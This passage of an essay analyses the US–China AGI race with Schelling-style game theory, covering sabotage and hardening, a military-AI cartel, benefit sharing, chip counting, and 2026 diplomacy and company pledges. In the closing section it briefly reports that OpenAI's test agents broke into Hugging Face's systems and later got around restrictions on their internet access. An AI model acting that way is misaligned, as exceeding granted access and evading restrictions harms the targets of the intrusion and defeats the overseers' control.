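In the earlier example, a government deciding whether to sabotage a rival should attack if it thinks the rival is more than 20 per cent likely to bid for dominance. If hardening reduces the chance that sabotage works from 50 to 10 per cent, that threshold rises to 100 per cent, so the government would never gain by attacking. The rival then no longer has to fear sabotage or rush to finish before it happens.

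Hardening makes an attack less likely, but it also makes a race more likely, because a government that can't stop its rival has more reason to race. In the table's example, the same change reduces the suspicion it can tolerate from 30 to 12 per cent. This matters much less if coming second is bearable. If the loss from coming second is 2 instead of 4.5, a government whose sabotage would work only one time in ten can still tolerate a suspicion of about 24 per cent.

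Hardening AI projects against sabotage makes most sense for countries that expect to survive a rival's lead, for instance because they can still deter it with nuclear weapons. If coming second would be fatal, hardening would remove the last check on a dash to AGI, though governments would also be quickest to attack by mistake in that case. Hardening looks like the better risk, given the evidence that sabotage usually causes only a delay and that nuclear deterrents are hard to disarm.

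A government can protect a data centre without hiding it. Thick walls, air defences and spare capacity elsewhere still let the rival count the buildings and follow their growth, whereas secrecy protects them by depriving the rival of that evidence. Dispersal falls between the two, because a thousand sites are harder to inspect than ten.

### A cartel for military AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thought governments should stop trying to control AI itself. In their view, AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are deeply mixed together. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about the host country's army, but to check what an AI model is for, they might need its algorithms and training data, which could reveal military weaknesses and commercial secrets.

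Vaynman and Volpe would instead make military uses of AI easier to recognise. The leading countries and companies would form a cartel and agree, for example, that AI in weapons must carry a digital watermark, run on special hardware or leave a record of its decisions that people can follow. Members would then audit one another. There is a precedent from the Cold War, when long-range missiles and space rockets were at first much the same. By the 1970s the military had put its missiles in underground silos, while civilian agencies launched large liquid-fuelled rockets from pads above ground, so anyone could tell them apart.

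The cartel would withhold military AI from countries that refused its rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, similarly restricted those exports to India until it granted the country an exemption in 2008. Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms supported the treaty against chemical weapons partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year in lost business.

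Vaynman and Volpe state in a footnote that their proposal depends on four conditions. AGI must not enable any country to eliminate its rivals, a secret lead must be short, cheating must bring little advantage, and the rules must not expose sensitive corporate information. If any of these conditions fails badly, they expect the temptation to cheat to be too strong for an agreement. The cartel could therefore calm a moderate rivalry but would probably fail in a race that both sides expected to be decisive.

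It also reveals little about who is closest to AGI. A watermark identifies an AI that its owner has already declared to be military, but the model a rival fears may be an ordinary commercial one. Vaynman and Volpe themselves expect that armed forces will be able to convert civilian AI to military use in hours instead of months. The cartel would be more useful in a crisis over drones or missiles, where a government needs to know whether the craft approaching its coast are armed.

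### Sharing the gains

A country that expects to benefit from its rival's AGI has less reason to race or attack. The leading country could promise a share of the profits, medicines or technology, or the two countries could develop AGI together in a programme that both could inspect. Supporters of a joint programme argue that it would bring roughly the same economic benefits as separate programmes, with a much lower risk of war.

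Sharing reduces both the winner's gain and the loser's loss. In the example, suppose the winner must hand over benefits worth 1. Racing alone then yields −0.5 instead of 0.5, coming second yields −3.5 instead of −4.5, and the suspicion a side can tolerate rises from 10 to 30 per cent. If both sides think there is only an even chance that the winner would share, the figure is 20 per cent, so even a doubtful promise helps, although much less than one that both sides believe.

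The main objection, which Fearon raised about rising powers, is that nobody can force the leader to keep its promise once it is far ahead. According to Mueller, such agreements therefore work best if the benefits arrive continuously, depend on good behaviour and leave neither side much reason to break the bargain. The old practice of exchanging hostages suggests another safeguard. Before pulling ahead, the leader could place some of its most valuable computers in the rival's territory, where the rival could seize them if the leader broke its word. But the seized computers would also strengthen the rival, so the leader would be reluctant to hand over enough to make the promise secure.

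Joint development avoids some of this problem, since each country would have its own people in the programme and would see a breakthrough when it happened. But those people would also take home what they learned. Mueller warned that sharing technology can make a rival less hostile but more able to attack. If the partners fell out when the work was nearly done, both would know how to finish it alone, and the race would resume with less time left than before.

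### Counting chips

Schelling thought information about missile numbers could help limit an arms race as well as catch cheats. Suppose each side feels safe as long as the other has fewer than twice as many missiles. If both know the true numbers, they can stop at a modest level, but if neither does, each has to build against the largest force the other might have. Schelling thought the Soviet Union might even benefit from showing that it had fewer missiles than Americans feared, since an exaggerated estimate could set off an American building programme that the Russians would have to match.

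Computing power is the part of an AI programme most like missiles, because inspectors can count chips. The number of chips, their speed and the time available limit how large a model a country can train. Suppose a training run needs 10,000 chips for 100 days. A secret site with 1,000 of the same chips would need 1,000 days, or nearly three years. A government that had accounted for all but 1,000 of its rival's chips could be fairly confident that no secret run of that size would finish soon.

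The confidence would not last. If better methods cut the computing needed for a run to a third each year, after two years the secret site could do the same run in about 111 days. Under an agreement based on counting chips, both sides would have to keep lowering the limits and agree on how fast methods were improving. Counting also depends on governments knowing how many chips exist. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that AI has as tight a bottleneck as some other technologies, and point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built competitive models despite American export controls.

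Governments object more strongly to checks on what the chips are doing, which could expose the secrets they most want to keep. Schelling's distinction between guilt and innocence suggests a partial answer. A government can prove that a data centre is not training a dangerous model without revealing its software. It can switch the machines off in front of inspectors, who need only count them and check that they are drawing no power. A government would be unlikely to do this every day, but it might in a crisis. The shutdown would prove nothing about machines the inspectors had never seen, so it would be much more convincing if they had kept a good count beforehand.

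### What governments and companies have done

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced that it would set up a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The different names may mean little, since Beijing also said that it valued Washington's use of the term "Super Intelligence".

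The incident channel is close to what Schelling recommended. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another American company. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an American attack. A channel lets one government quickly tell the other that something was an accident. Schelling thought this would rarely be enough, because a government planning an attack would say the same. The two governments would also need to agree in advance on what evidence each could demand, such as computer records or a visit by inspectors already in the country.

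Dangers that threaten both countries are the easiest subject for the dialogue. Mazarr suggests coordinating against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a set of game models published by RAND, includes a version in which the risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation accumulate. Root concluded that such risks could create conditions for cooperation. Talks about these dangers would also give officials practice in dealing with each other, but would not reduce the fear of a decisive lead.

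American companies have taken some steps of their own. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Schelling had this kind of reciprocal step in mind, where one side acts and invites the other to do the same. But evaluators do not slow development, and coordination on pace would require the participation of companies that have not agreed to it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

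The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Audits may make American AI safer, and so reduce the risk of an accident that would harm China too. But they will do little to reassure Chinese officials about American intentions unless those officials can see the results and have reason to believe them.

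OpenAI went further that month and paused the training of its latest models after its agents got around restrictions on their internet access. A foreign government would have struggled to use this as a signal. Instruments abroad can detect most nuclear tests, so each side in 1960 could at least partly check the other's restraint, but nobody in Beijing could confirm that a training run in an American data centre had stopped. OpenAI was also responding to its own safety problems and did not suggest that a rival should do the same.

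If countries paused AI development, they would also have to work out how to end the pause. Schelling saw a similar problem with two military forces on high alert, because whichever stood down first would be exposed to attack. With an AI pause, the danger is that one country resumes first and gains a lead. In both cases, the two sides need to agree on a schedule in advance and have a way to check that each is following it.

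A company's rules about when it will pause can also make reciprocity impossible. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Only one competitor at a time can have such a lead, so companies in a close race would all keep going if they all adopted this rule. Under the nuclear test moratorium, each side stopped on the condition that the other had stopped too, which both could do at once.
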